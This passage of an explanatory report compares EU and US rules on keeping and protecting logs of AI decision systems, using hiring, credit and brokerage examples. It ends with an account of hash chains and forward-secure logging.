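However, access controls offer little protection against people who already have access. Horizon's controls, for example, did not restrain Fujitsu's support staff. Backups have a similar weakness if the same administrator controls both the log and its backup, because that person can edit them to match. Stronger protection is worth paying for when whoever keeps the log could lose a lot from an accurate record and the affected person has little other evidence. Both conditions apply to the ranking system, where a rejected applicant sees only the rejection.

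Even then, the employer could log only the score, the system version, whether the recruiter opened the application and any override, leaving out the scrolling. It could also regularly send a copy of the log to an outside auditor. In the Tesla case, the plaintiffs recovered the snapshot without any special logging technology because the police had kept the car's computers for five years.

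## What logs does EU law require, and must they be unalterable?

The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and providers and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. It does not require the logs to be unalterable. The logging articles do not mention immutability, tampering, hashes or write-once storage, although sellers of logging software often present such features as legal requirements. The Act arguably implies some protection against changes, and other EU rules expressly require it of financial firms and cloud companies.

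### What the system must record

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. This is a design duty, so it falls on the vendor. A spreadsheet that the Dublin recruiter fills in by hand would not satisfy it. The lifetime requirement applies to the system's ability to record events, and other articles govern how long the entries must be kept.

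The log must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
- helping the provider monitor the system after selling it;
- helping the deployer monitor the system in operation.

A sudden fall in scores for applicants with foreign degrees would be relevant to the first purpose, and so would an update that changed how the system weighs experience. The vendor needs data from many customers for its monitoring, because a single office may not notice a fault that affects one applicant in a thousand.

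The purposes of logging listed in Article 12 do not include helping a rejected applicant prove a case. The article does not expressly require the log to show whether the recruiter opened application 2217 or why the recruiter overrode its score. A vendor could argue that scores, times and error messages are enough for a ranking tool. The better view is probably that an employer cannot monitor the system properly without knowing what its staff do with the rankings, but the article largely lets the provider choose which events to log.

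Only remote biometric identification has a fixed minimum for what the log must contain. The log must show when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input data led to a match, and who verified the results. Recording who verified the results lets an inspector check the two-person rule in Article 14(5). If a camera system compares 40,000 faces with a watchlist and finds 12 matches, the minimum covers the 12 matching images. The other faces are not stored for this purpose, so an inspector cannot use the log to find people the system should have matched but missed.

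For other systems, the Spanish agency's non-binding Guide 12, on records, gives a better idea of what a useful log contains (AESIA, 2025). Its example is a system that evaluates employees for promotion, which is similar to the Dublin tool. The log would record who did what and when, the candidates' profiles and scores, the final decisions with reasons, and any alerts about discriminatory patterns. To choose which events to log, the organisation goes through the measures in its risk-management plan and decides which will need evidence later.

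### Six months for logs, ten years for technical documentation

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs, and Article 26(6) requires deployers to do the same. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's intended purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, in particular data-protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep their AI logs with the records that EU financial-services law already requires.

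Each company is responsible only for the logs under its control. Whoever hosts the ranking system will hold most of the log, whether that is the vendor on its own servers or the employer in its own data centre. If the vendor stores the scores and the employer stores the recruiter's decisions, neither can give a full account of application 2217 on its own. The vendor's instructions must, where relevant, explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs, but the contract should also settle who keeps which entries and how the other side gets a copy.

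Six months is a short time to keep logs that may be needed in a hiring dispute. Suppose the vendor first sells its system in January 2028, so the exemption for older systems does not apply, and the system scores application 2217 on 3 March. If six months were the appropriate period, the employer could delete the log entry in early September. A job applicant in Ireland normally has six months to bring a discrimination claim, but the Workplace Relations Commission can extend this to twelve for reasonable cause. The employer could therefore lawfully delete the best evidence before the applicant brings a claim.

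The phrase about intended purpose suggests a longer period in such cases. AESIA advises organisations to keep records that guard against discrimination for as long as they may need to analyse past decisions. CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), the draft European standard on logging, would similarly require logs to be kept until harm can be identified and attributed, if a hazard that the provider has identified could cause irreversible harm. For a person who lost a job because of a biased score, that could take well over six months.

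Article 18 requires the provider to keep a separate set of records, the technical documentation, for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. It describes how the provider designed and tested the system and plans to monitor it. AESIA notes that it includes test logs and signed, dated test reports, so the ten-year rule covers those logs but not the logs from daily use in Dublin. In 2035 an investigator could find out how the vendor had tested the ranking system for bias, but might find no record of the score it gave application 2217.

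### Access to logs, and evidence after a serious incident

Article 21 of the AI Act requires a provider to give a competent authority access to the automatic logs the provider controls if the authority makes a reasoned request. Deployers must also cooperate with the authorities. The Act extends the EU's general market-surveillance law to deployers, so authorities can demand relevant data from them. The Act does not give applicants a right to see the log themselves. Applicant 2217 would have to request personal data under the GDPR, ask a tribunal to order disclosure, or complain to an authority, which might not investigate.

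An authority that obtains a log under Article 21 still has to trust the company it is investigating not to have altered it, because the article does not require the provider to show that the log is unchanged since the day of the event.

Article 73, on serious incidents, is the closest the Act comes to a rule on preserving evidence. The provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, generally within 15 days of learning of it and sooner in the most serious cases, such as a death. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Serious incidents include breaches of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights, so a ranking system's consistent marking down of women could qualify.

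This duty covers only changes to the AI system, so it is much narrower than a freeze on evidence. A provider could argue that a log on a separate server is not part of that system. The duty falls on the provider, and on a deployer only if the deployer cannot reach the provider. Once the provider has informed the authority, it may retrain its model without permission.

Article 73 also does not expressly suspend the deletion of old logs. AESIA's guidance covers this better, advising that an organisation should not destroy records involved in legal proceedings until someone authorises it, and should document every deletion. An employer that followed this advice would switch off automatic deletion as soon as a claim arrived. AllRide lost its case because it failed to do so.

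### Does the Act imply protection against tampering?

The argument for an implied duty is based on what the logs are for. Article 12 requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. In the draft standard, CEN explains this traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was working, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version on sale and stayed within its intended purpose. An authority could hardly verify this from a log that the provider might have edited, so an editable log provides very little traceability.

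A court could accept all of this and still leave the method to the provider. Tight permissions and regular copies sent to an outside auditor might be enough for a ranking tool. The argument supports requiring a log that people can trust, but not specifically one that uses hash chains. A vendor's claim that "the AI Act requires immutable logs" goes well beyond that argument.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity and to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Since intruders often erase their traces, a secure system should presumably protect its log too, but Article 15 does not mention logs. The rule on third parties also would not cover a manager who adds a false line about a human review.

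The GDPR already applies to the log because the log contains personal data. The employer must protect that data against unauthorised processing and accidental loss, so it would have to stop a support engineer from changing applicants' scores without permission. This rule less clearly prohibits a change the employer approved, though a false entry about an applicant could still breach the GDPR's separate accuracy requirement.

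### Spain's guidance

AESIA's Guide 12 is more explicit about tampering than the Act. Its principles for records include integrity and authenticity. Integrity means that the records are accurate, complete and free of unauthorised changes. Authenticity means that the system legitimately created them and no unauthorised user has tampered with them.

The part on storage recommends fairly conventional measures for applying these principles. An organisation should protect its records against unauthorised access, unwanted modification, loss and destruction. It might use several servers so that the failure of one does not destroy the log, restrict who can open the log, train the staff responsible and review these controls regularly. AESIA also wants the organisation to record who accesses the log, their permission level, their location and the time. People who need to consult the records can use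 a copy kept elsewhere to avoid putting the original at risk.

These measures would make tampering harder and could help the employer trace it, but they would give applicant 2217 little assurance because the guide does not call for hashes or a copy outside the organisation's control. In AESIA's sample division of responsibilities, the system administrator can both run the record systems and manage their storage. The example assigns access control to the information security office and suggests an independent professional for capturing the records, but an employer worried about its own administrator would also need to put somebody else in charge of storage.

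The guide dates from December 2025, before the Digital Omnibus, and AESIA plans to update it.

### Two draft standards on logging

Providers will probably look to standards for more detail, and two on logging are in preparation. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, describes how to log events in AI systems, whatever law applies to them. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, connects that technical work to Article 12 and refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for part of its content. Smith's newsletter article *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) explains that this division is deliberate. Under a cooperation agreement in force since 1991, ISO takes the lead where experts already agree on a problem, and CEN works alongside it or builds on the result. The European standard then adds the annex that maps its clauses to the AI Act, which a provider needs for the presumption of compliance.

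CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the November 2025 draft of the international standard, groups the events that should trigger a log entry under three headings:

| Source of the trigger | Examples in the draft | What this could mean in Dublin |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, outlier inputs, user requests and their outcomes | The system cannot read a scanned CV |
| Automated monitoring | Unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's domain, model drift | Average scores for women fall over several months |
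| Human oversight | Manual interventions and audits | The recruiter moves application 2217 to the interview list |

The third heading would add overrides to the log, which Article 12 does not expressly do. The European draft may go further, because it defines an event to include an expected change that does not occur. For example, if the employer expects its recruiter to open every application before rejecting it, rejecting an unopened application could count as an event.

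VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association that also sells consulting on the subject, describes what each log entry must contain. Most of the required details concern faults: error codes, their severity, the failed operation, any retries and the recovery steps taken. Entries also need context such as the time, the component and, where privacy permits, the user's identity. These details would help the vendor find out why the system misread a CV, but they seem less useful for showing whether a recruiter exercised any judgment.

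Standards use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "can" for a possibility. Under the November draft of ISO/IEC 24970, organisations *shall* identify their security requirements for integrity and confidentiality, and *should* record entries in a way that preserves data integrity over time. Checking that log data "has not been tampered with" appears only in a list of things that logging *can* include. On that wording, a company could follow these clauses without checking its logs for tampering, as long as it had identified what protection it needed.

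The draft's storage clause is stricter about access. According to VDE, it requires rules on who may read, write or delete logs, as well as persistent storage and secure backups for legally required logs. A third party can have access only if it can guarantee the logs' confidentiality, integrity and availability, and delete them once it no longer needs them. But access rules do not reveal whether somebody has deleted a log without permission.

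The European draft has a clause headed "Log protection, life cycle coverage and privacy". Only the clause's heading is public, since the standards bodies sell the full text. The heading suggests that the drafters see protection as part of what Article 12 requires, but it does not show whether they want logs that reveal tampering or only restricted access. The clause must be short, because the contents list puts it on the same page as the rules on storage and retention and the start of the list of events to log. Elsewhere, the draft defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", without specifying how to achieve it.

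The rule on how well companies must protect these logs may therefore be in a document that an applicant would have to buy. The development of the standards has also drawn official criticism. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, raised the matter with the Commission on 27 November.

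Neither document is yet a published European standard. CEN put prEN 18229-1 out for comment on 28 May 2026, and a standards catalogue gives its publication date as 30 May 2027. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June 2026, according to Smith. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, an undated project page, lists it as "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which suggests that ISO has published it or expects to in 2026. The same page lists the European version as a final draft, and the catalogue gives its expected publication date as June 2027.

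If CEN keeps to this timetable and the EU immediately cites prEN 18229-1 in its Official Journal, providers will have about six months to apply the standard before the duties for Annex III systems begin. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the EU has so far cited only the quality-management standard, which it did in October.

### EU rules that do cover changes to logs

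EU rules for other fields address log tampering directly. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774 adds technical detail to DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms. Its article on logging requires firms to protect their logging systems and the information in them against tampering, deletion and unauthorised access. Firms must also have measures to detect when a logging system fails. Otherwise, an investigator may mistake a gap in the log for a period when nothing happened.

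Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690 sets similar rules under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law. It applies to cloud providers, data centres, managed service providers, online marketplaces and several other kinds of digital business. They must keep and back up their logs for a set period and protect them from unauthorised access or changes.

The EU adopted both the financial and cybersecurity regulations in 2024, the same year as the AI Act, so its institutions knew how to require protection for logs. A company accused of keeping an editable AI log would have a good argument that the EU deliberately left such a requirement out of the Act. The argument is not conclusive, because the two regulations fill in the technical detail of broader laws, while the AI Act leaves much of its technical detail to standards.

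Even these rules do not require logs to be unalterable. Neither prescribes hash chains or write-once (WORM) storage, and a firm might comply by using strict permissions, monitoring and backups. The cybersecurity regulation concerns unauthorised changes, so it offers less protection against changes that senior managers have approved. The financial regulation's reference to tampering seems broad enough to cover some changes that managers approve.

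Both regulations can affect AI logs indirectly. A Dublin bank that uses AI to score loan applicants must protect the logs of its computer systems under the financial regulation, however Article 12 is interpreted. This duty is clearest for records of who logged in and who changed the software, because the regulation lists such events. It is less clear for a loan officer's reasons for overriding a score. The vendor of the ranking system could come under the cybersecurity regulation if it supplies its product as a cloud service and is large enough for NIS2 to apply.

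An employer that runs hotels or shops would normally fall outside both. Until a standard or a court makes the AI Act's requirements more specific, the employer has to decide how much protection its hiring log needs beyond what the GDPR requires.

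## Which US rules require records that cannot be silently changed?

The US rules that deal most directly with altered records cover brokerages, drug makers and federal computer systems, and most are older than modern AI. Whether they apply to an AI system depends on the industry that uses it. A Denver brokerage must be able to show whether anyone has changed its stored copies of its chatbot's messages to customers. A Denver hotel that uses AI to rank job applicants must keep records for years, but Colorado's AI act does not stop it from keeping them in a file that any manager can edit.

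### Brokerages: block changes or record them

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, specifies in Rule 17a-4 which records brokerages must keep, for how long and in what form. The SEC's compliance guide, *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers*, explains that a requirement dating from 1997 once made firms keep electronic records exclusively in write once, read many (WORM) storage, which blocks changes and deletion.

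In October 2022 the SEC added an alternative. A firm can now use a system that allows changes, as long as the system keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail. According to eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, the government's online copy of the rule, the trail must include:

- every modification or deletion of the record or any part of it;
- the date and time of each action that created, modified or deleted the record;
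- the identity of the individual who did it, "if applicable";
- any other information needed to show that the record is authentic and to re-create the original.

The last item is the most demanding. Suppose the brokerage's chatbot tells a customer that a bond fund is low-risk, the customer loses money, and a manager changes the stored copy to "high-risk". A log entry showing that the manager edited the message at 14:07 would reveal the change, but not what the customer had read. The system must also preserve the words "low-risk", or enough information to restore them.

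The SEC gave up its WORM-only rule mainly because it did not fit how firms work. Dechert's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rule 17a-4 Electronic Recordkeeping Requirement* (2022) notes that many brokerages run their business on systems they constantly update. Such a firm could comply only by copying its records into a separate WORM archive for regulators. Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* reports that the change could reduce the need for two systems. In the SEC's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements*, then-chair Gary Gensler also pointed to 25 years of technical change since the last update.

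The audit-trail option requires more trust in the firm than WORM does, because an audit trail is reliable only if the trail itself is protected. The rule requires the trail to maintain security and ensure authenticity, but lets the firm choose the method. Firms that choose WORM must also have an audit system that tracks who entered or changed records, since someone could edit a message before it reaches the archive.

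WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) explains that the duty does not apply to every version of a figure that changes with each trade during the day. But under either option, the system must automatically verify that it is storing records completely and accurately, and the firm needs a backup or an equivalent.

Rule 17a-4 also covers regulators' access to records, which the EU's logging articles largely leave to requests from authorities. A senior executive or an outside party must sign a promise to give regulators the records if the firm fails to do so. A cloud company that stores the records must file its own undertaking with the SEC. The version written for cloud storage includes a promise not to impede access.

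### How long brokerages keep records, and which ones

Brokerages must keep core financial records, such as ledgers and daily lists of trades, for six years. They must keep business communications, which would include a chatbot's messages to customers, for three years. Both kinds of record must be easily accessible for the first two years. Brokerages must keep corporate charters and minute books for as long as the firm exists.

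Reports that check customer accounts for unusual activity have a shorter retention period of 18 months. A firm need not store them if it can promptly produce them on request, but this exception is awkward for a firm that uses AI to flag suspicious trades. If changes to the system prevent it from reproducing an old report in the original format, it must explain each change that affected the report. If it cannot reproduce the report in any format, it must supply the parameters it used at the time. Saving the reports would probably be simpler for a firm whose vendor retrains the model every month.

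The rule covers brokers, dealers and certain exchange members, including those that also deal in security-based swaps, a type of derivative. A parallel rule, 18a-6, gives stand-alone swap dealers the same choice between WORM and an audit trail, according to WilmerHale. Investment advisers that are not also brokerages follow another rule, which requires them to safeguard records against alteration but does not mandate either format.

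Even at a brokerage, the rule would do little for a rejected job applicant. The firm must keep the employment applications of its brokers and other associated staff until three years after they leave. It has no such duty for applicants it rejects, and a ranking of applicants is probably not a record of its securities business.

Neither option preserves a message that never enters the system. In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay the SEC $125 million for failing to keep business messages that employees had sent by WhatsApp, text and personal email.

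### Drugs and medical devices: earlier entries stay visible

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also issued its main rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, in 1997. From the start, the rule allowed companies to change their records, provided the system recorded the change. Part 11 applies to electronic records that other FDA rules require, such as test results for a batch of tablets or data from a clinical trial.

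Section 11.10(e) requires "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" that independently record when operators create, modify or delete records. Changes must not obscure what the record contained before. The company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record and let the FDA inspect and copy it. For a drug's batch records, the company must keep the trail for at least one year after the batch expires.

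Suppose a drug maker uses AI to inspect vials. The system rejects vial 812 for a crack at 09:14, and an inspector accepts it at 09:20. If FDA rules require this record, it must show the acceptance without hiding the rejection, so it also documents human oversight. If the inspector signs electronically, the signature must show the inspector's name, the date and time, and its meaning, such as "review" or "approval". The company must also link the signature to the record so that nobody can copy the signature onto another record. The AI Act does not similarly require a Dublin recruiter who confirms a rejection to state what the click means.

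Part 11 is weaker in practice than its text suggests. The audit-trail clause refers to operators' entries and actions, so it may not cover every step an AI system takes by itself. In 2003 guidance, the FDA also said it would use discretion in enforcing the clause and advised companies to base decisions about audit trails on risk. Companies must still meet the underlying rules on reliable records, and the FDA has criticised drug makers in warning letters for laboratory software without a working audit trail.

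### Health data: the log is less protected than the patient's file

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, covers health plans, most health-care providers and the companies that handle patient data for them. eCFR's *Technical safeguards* requires these organisations to record and examine activity in systems that contain or use electronic health information, and to protect that information from improper alteration or destruction.

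These duties fall slightly short of requiring a tamper-resistant log. The second duty protects the patient's information, so a hospital must guard against a clerk improperly changing a blood-test result. It does not expressly require the hospital to stop an administrator from deleting the log entry that shows who opened the file, although it may if the log itself contains patient information. The rule also calls for an electronic way to confirm that nobody has altered health data without authorisation, but this measure is "addressable", which means an organisation can decide that it is not reasonable and appropriate, document why, and use an equivalent measure where that is reasonable.

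In a January 2025 proposal, HHS, the US health department, acknowledged that the current rule does not specify what data the audit controls must gather or how often anyone should review the reports. It proposed requiring organisations to monitor and record all activity in the relevant systems in real time and to alert staff to signs of unauthorised use. This would be a considerable change for a hospital that now checks its logs every few months. The proposal is not close to becoming law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), HHS has delayed its target for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the project as a long-term action. The firm suspects that HHS will adopt only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones.

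In a footnote to the proposal, HHS describes a stricter requirement from a federal certification programme for health software. To meet the programme's audit criteria, a product must be able to detect whether someone has altered an audit log, and it must not be able to change, overwrite or delete the actions it has recorded. The programme certifies products, so a hospital that built its own AI tool would not necessarily have to give it the same protection.

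HIPAA's six-year retention period, set out in eCFR's *Policies and procedures and documentation requirements*, applies to written policies and to actions, activities and assessments that the Security Rule requires an organisation to document. The provision does not mention audit logs, although companies that sell logging products often state that HIPAA requires hospitals to keep them for six years. Keeping them that long is still sensible, because the government has six years from a violation to begin a penalty case.

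HIPAA's definition of protected health information excludes employment records that a hospital holds as an employer. A Denver hospital that uses one AI system to read scans and another to rank nurses for a job would therefore need HIPAA audit controls for the scan-reading system, but not for the ranking system if it contained only employment records.

### Federal systems: the NIST controls

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the most detailed US instructions on protecting logs in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. Under control AU-9, organisations should protect audit information and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and alert designated staff if they detect any of these. The catalogue also offers stronger versions, including write-once media, cryptographic protection, and two-person approval for certain actions, such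 as deleting a log.

The controls an agency must apply depend on how much harm a failure of the system could cause. For low-impact systems, the basic control is enough. For moderate-impact systems, the agency must also allow only some of its administrators to manage the logs. For high-impact systems, it must add cryptographic protection and store copies of the logs on a physically separate system. NIST does not include write-once media in the standard set of controls, even for high-impact systems.

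Control AU-10, on non-repudiation, calls for "irrefutable evidence" that a person, or a process acting for that person, performed a particular action. The agency chooses which actions to cover. If it covered approvals of benefit denials, for example, an official who approved one could not plausibly claim later that somebody else had. The evidence would not show whether the official had read the file. AU-10 is in the standard set of controls only for high-impact systems, so many systems that agencies use to make decisions about people may not need it.

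These controls bind federal agencies under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, except for national security systems, which have their own rules. They also bind contractors that run systems for agencies, and cloud companies usually have to meet a version of them to sell to the government. A federal office that uses AI to rank job applicants must therefore protect its logs from unauthorised changes. A private employer doing the same may have no such duty, though it can adopt the controls voluntarily. Each agency sets its own retention period under the catalogue, but in 2021 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to keep most security logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 in cheaper "cold" storage.

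### Hiring: long retention, no protection

The laws that cover the Denver employer's ranking system require the employer to keep records but don't address whether anyone can change them. Under Colorado's SB 26-189, a deployer must keep the records reasonably necessary to show compliance for at least three years after a consequential decision, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The vendor has a similar duty that lasts three years from the creation of each record. PPC Land's *Colorado passes SB 26-189* lists version identifiers, changelogs and notices of material updates among the records a vendor must keep. Together, these could show which version of the system scored an application and how it differed from the previous one.

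Colorado's POWR Act, an older law on workplace discrimination and harassment, has required employers since August 2023 to keep personnel and employment records for at least five years. These include application forms and other hiring records, so they probably include the scores. An employer that relied on the AI act and deleted everything after three years could therefore break the POWR Act.

The California Civil Rights Council's employment regulations address AI by name. In force since 1 October 2025, they require employers with five or more employees to keep "automated-decision system data" for at least four years. This includes data about individual applicants and the system's results. Once an employer learns of a discrimination complaint, it must keep the relevant records until the case is over. The regulations cover even systems that only help a person decide, so a Sacramento employer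 must keep the scores even if its recruiter reviews them carefully enough that California's privacy rules on ADMT don't apply.

None of these laws requires an audit trail, but one would help a Colorado employer rebut the presumption that a ranking influenced its decision.

### Credit: the reasons determine the log

Regulation B implements the federal law against discrimination in lending. It does not mention logs of AI decisions, but a lender that uses AI to make credit decisions could hardly comply without keeping them. The lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. The reasons must be the ones that actually led to the refusal, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

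The official commentary on the regulation describes one way to find them. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and picks the factors with the largest shortfalls:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| Missed payments | 10 | 22 | 12 |
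| Income | 25 | 28 | 3 |

Here the lender would give a short credit history and missed payments as the main reasons. To identify them, it needs the applicant's data, the points for each factor, the averages and the version of the scoring system. A log containing only the total of 47 points would not be enough.

Modern machine-learning models make this harder because they often don't assign a fixed number of points to each factor. The lender has to estimate how much each input contributed, using the same version of the model that made the decision. If the vendor replaces that version in April, a lender that saved neither the model nor the estimates may be unable to explain a refusal from March. A lender is safer if it calculates and records the reasons when the system makes the decision.

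The log should also record whether a person or the automated system refused the loan. If the applicant passed the automated score but a loan officer then refused the loan, the commentary requires reasons from the officer's own assessment, so the lender must separate that assessment from the system's.

Regulation B requires lenders to keep the application, the information they used and the statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying a consumer of the decision, or generally 12 months for business credit. It does not require them to prevent or record changes to these records during that time.

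### When a log reaches court

Federal law punishes some record tampering in any industry. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1519, anyone who knowingly alters, destroys or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors charged Cruise under this law for the crash report that omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian. In civil cases, a judge can order remedies when electronic evidence is lost because a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it. The judge can generally impose the harshest remedies, such as default judgment, only if the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence. These penalties may not deter someone from editing an ordinary log, because the edit may leave no trace.

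A party that wants to use a log as evidence must first show that it is what the party claims. Since 2017, Federal Rules of Evidence 902(13) and 902(14) have allowed a qualified person to do this with a written certificate, which can save the cost of calling a witness. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic system that produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data, which experts usually authenticate by comparing hashes. If the Denver employer copies its hiring log for a court, matching hashes show that the copy is faithful, but not that the original was unedited before it was copied.

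The *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) points out that a certificate does not make an AI system's output reliable either. The committee, which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, has proposed Rule 707 to address this. If a party offers AI output without an expert, and that output would count as expert testimony coming from a person, it would have to meet the reliability tests that apply to experts. Under a May 2026 redraft, the party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result.

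Under the draft note to the rule, judges would be expected to consider, as part of that test, what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. If the Denver employer offered the score of 38 to prove that applicant 2217 was unqualified, the rule could apply. It probably would not apply if the employer offered the log only to show when the recruiter opened the application, because opening an application is an event, not an opinion.

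Rule 707 may never take effect. The committee decided on 7 May 2026 not to advance it, and the committee above it took no action in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years away. The drafters scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether they needed the rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI evidence. For now, judges must apply the existing rules to AI output.

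### The record rules compared

| Rule | Who is covered | Retention period | Changes to records |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4(f) | Brokers, dealers and certain exchange members | Six years for core financial records, three for communications | Forbidden under WORM, or recorded in an audit trail |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Companies that keep FDA-required records electronically | As long as the underlying record | Recorded, with earlier entries still visible |
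| HIPAA Security Rule | Health plans, most providers and their data contractors | Six years for required documentation; audit logs not named | Improper changes to health data forbidden; changes to logs not expressly addressed |
| NIST SP 800-53, AU-9 and AU-10 | Federal agencies and contractors that run their systems | Set by the agency | Unauthorised changes forbidden, with alerts when detected |
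| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers of covered ADMT | Three years | Not addressed |
| Colorado POWR Act | Employers | Five years | Not addressed |
| California civil-rights regulations | Employers with five or more employees | Four years | Not addressed |
| Regulation B | Lenders | 25 months for consumer credit, generally 12 for business credit | Not addressed |
| 18 U.S.C. § 1519 | Everyone | None | Forbidden if meant to obstruct a federal matter |

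## How does a tamper-resistant log work?

A tamper-resistant log combines a calculation that exposes later changes with storage or outside copies that the organisation running the log cannot alter. The calculation doesn't need much computing power, but by itself it gives little protection against that organisation. It is harder to place a small piece of evidence outside the organisation's control before anyone has a reason to change it.

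### The hash chain

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns data of any length into a 32-byte fingerprint called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

A hash chain calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || m(i))

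Here m(i) is entry number i, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses an agreed starting value, such as a row of zeros. Since h(3) depends on h(2), and h(2) depends on h(1), the latest hash depends on every entry in the log and on their order.

Suppose the Denver log has three entries about application 2217. Someone later edits the middle one, changing the recorded time that the recruiter had the application open from 4 seconds to 400. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

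| Entry | Content | Original hash | Hash recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:42, version 4.1 of the system gives a score of 38 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 15:10, recruiter opens the application for 4 seconds (later changed to 400) and moves it to the interview list | b290 | 41fa |
| 3 | 16:05, system sends the applicant an interview notice | e85d | 0c37 |

A checker who recalculates the hash of entry 2 gets 41fa, while the log still contains b290, so the edit is obvious. If the editor also replaces b290 with 41fa, entry 3 no longer matches, because its stored hash, e85d, was computed from b290. Deleting entry 2 or swapping it with entry 3 would also break the chain.

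The checker must reproduce each entry byte for byte. Common file formats can write the same data in several ways, such as 38 or 38.0, and a harmless difference would look like tampering. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a logging system for AI agents that avoids this problem with an encoding that fixes the order of the fields and the format of the numbers.

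### Why the keeper can still rewrite the log

The formula contains no secret, so an administrator who controls the whole log can edit entry 2 and then recalculate every hash after it. An ordinary laptop can do this for a million entries in seconds, and the new chain will pass every check.

The end of the chain is weak even against an attacker who does not recalculate the rest of the chain after making a change. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. Checking the chain revealed nine of the ten changes but not the one to the final entry, because no later entry refers back to it. An attacker who recalculated the rest of the chain would have escaped detection at all ten positions.

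The simplest answer is to give someone else a copy of the latest hash. If the employer sends e85d to an outside auditor at 17:00 on 3 March, a rewritten chain that ends in 0c37 will not match the auditor's copy. The auditor stores only 32 bytes and does not have to see any applications. However, the copy protects only what was in the log at 17:00. If an administrator had rewritten entry 2 at 16:30, the auditor would have received the hash of the false version.

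The Denver and Dublin logs could also regularly record each other's latest hash, so that anyone rewriting one office's history would have to rewrite the other's too. This adds very little protection if the same administrator runs both logs.

### Signatures, and keys that the software destroys

The employer's software could also sign each hash with a private key, and anyone could check the signature with the matching public key. A manager who can edit the file but does not have the key could no longer forge a valid entry, although an administrator with access to the key still could. Many systems instead use a message authentication code (MAC), a tag that the software calculates from the data and a secret key. MACs are much faster than signatures, but the same key makes and checks the tag, so anyone who can verify an entry can also forge one.

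In the late 1990s the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed changing the key continually, so that a thief who steals today's key cannot forge yesterday's entries. They called this property forward integrity. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, built a complete logging scheme around the same idea. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Before logging starts, the logging machine shares a secret key, A(0), with a trusted machine elsewhere.
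2. For each entry, the logging machine extends the hash chain and uses the current key to calculate a tag for the newest hash.
3. It then hashes the key to get the next one, A(j+1) = H(A(j)), and erases the old key.

An intruder who breaks in after entry 500 finds the key for the next entry and can calculate all the later keys from it. The intruder can't calculate the earlier keys, because nobody can run a hash function backwards. The trusted machine still has A(0), so it can calculate every key and check every tag.

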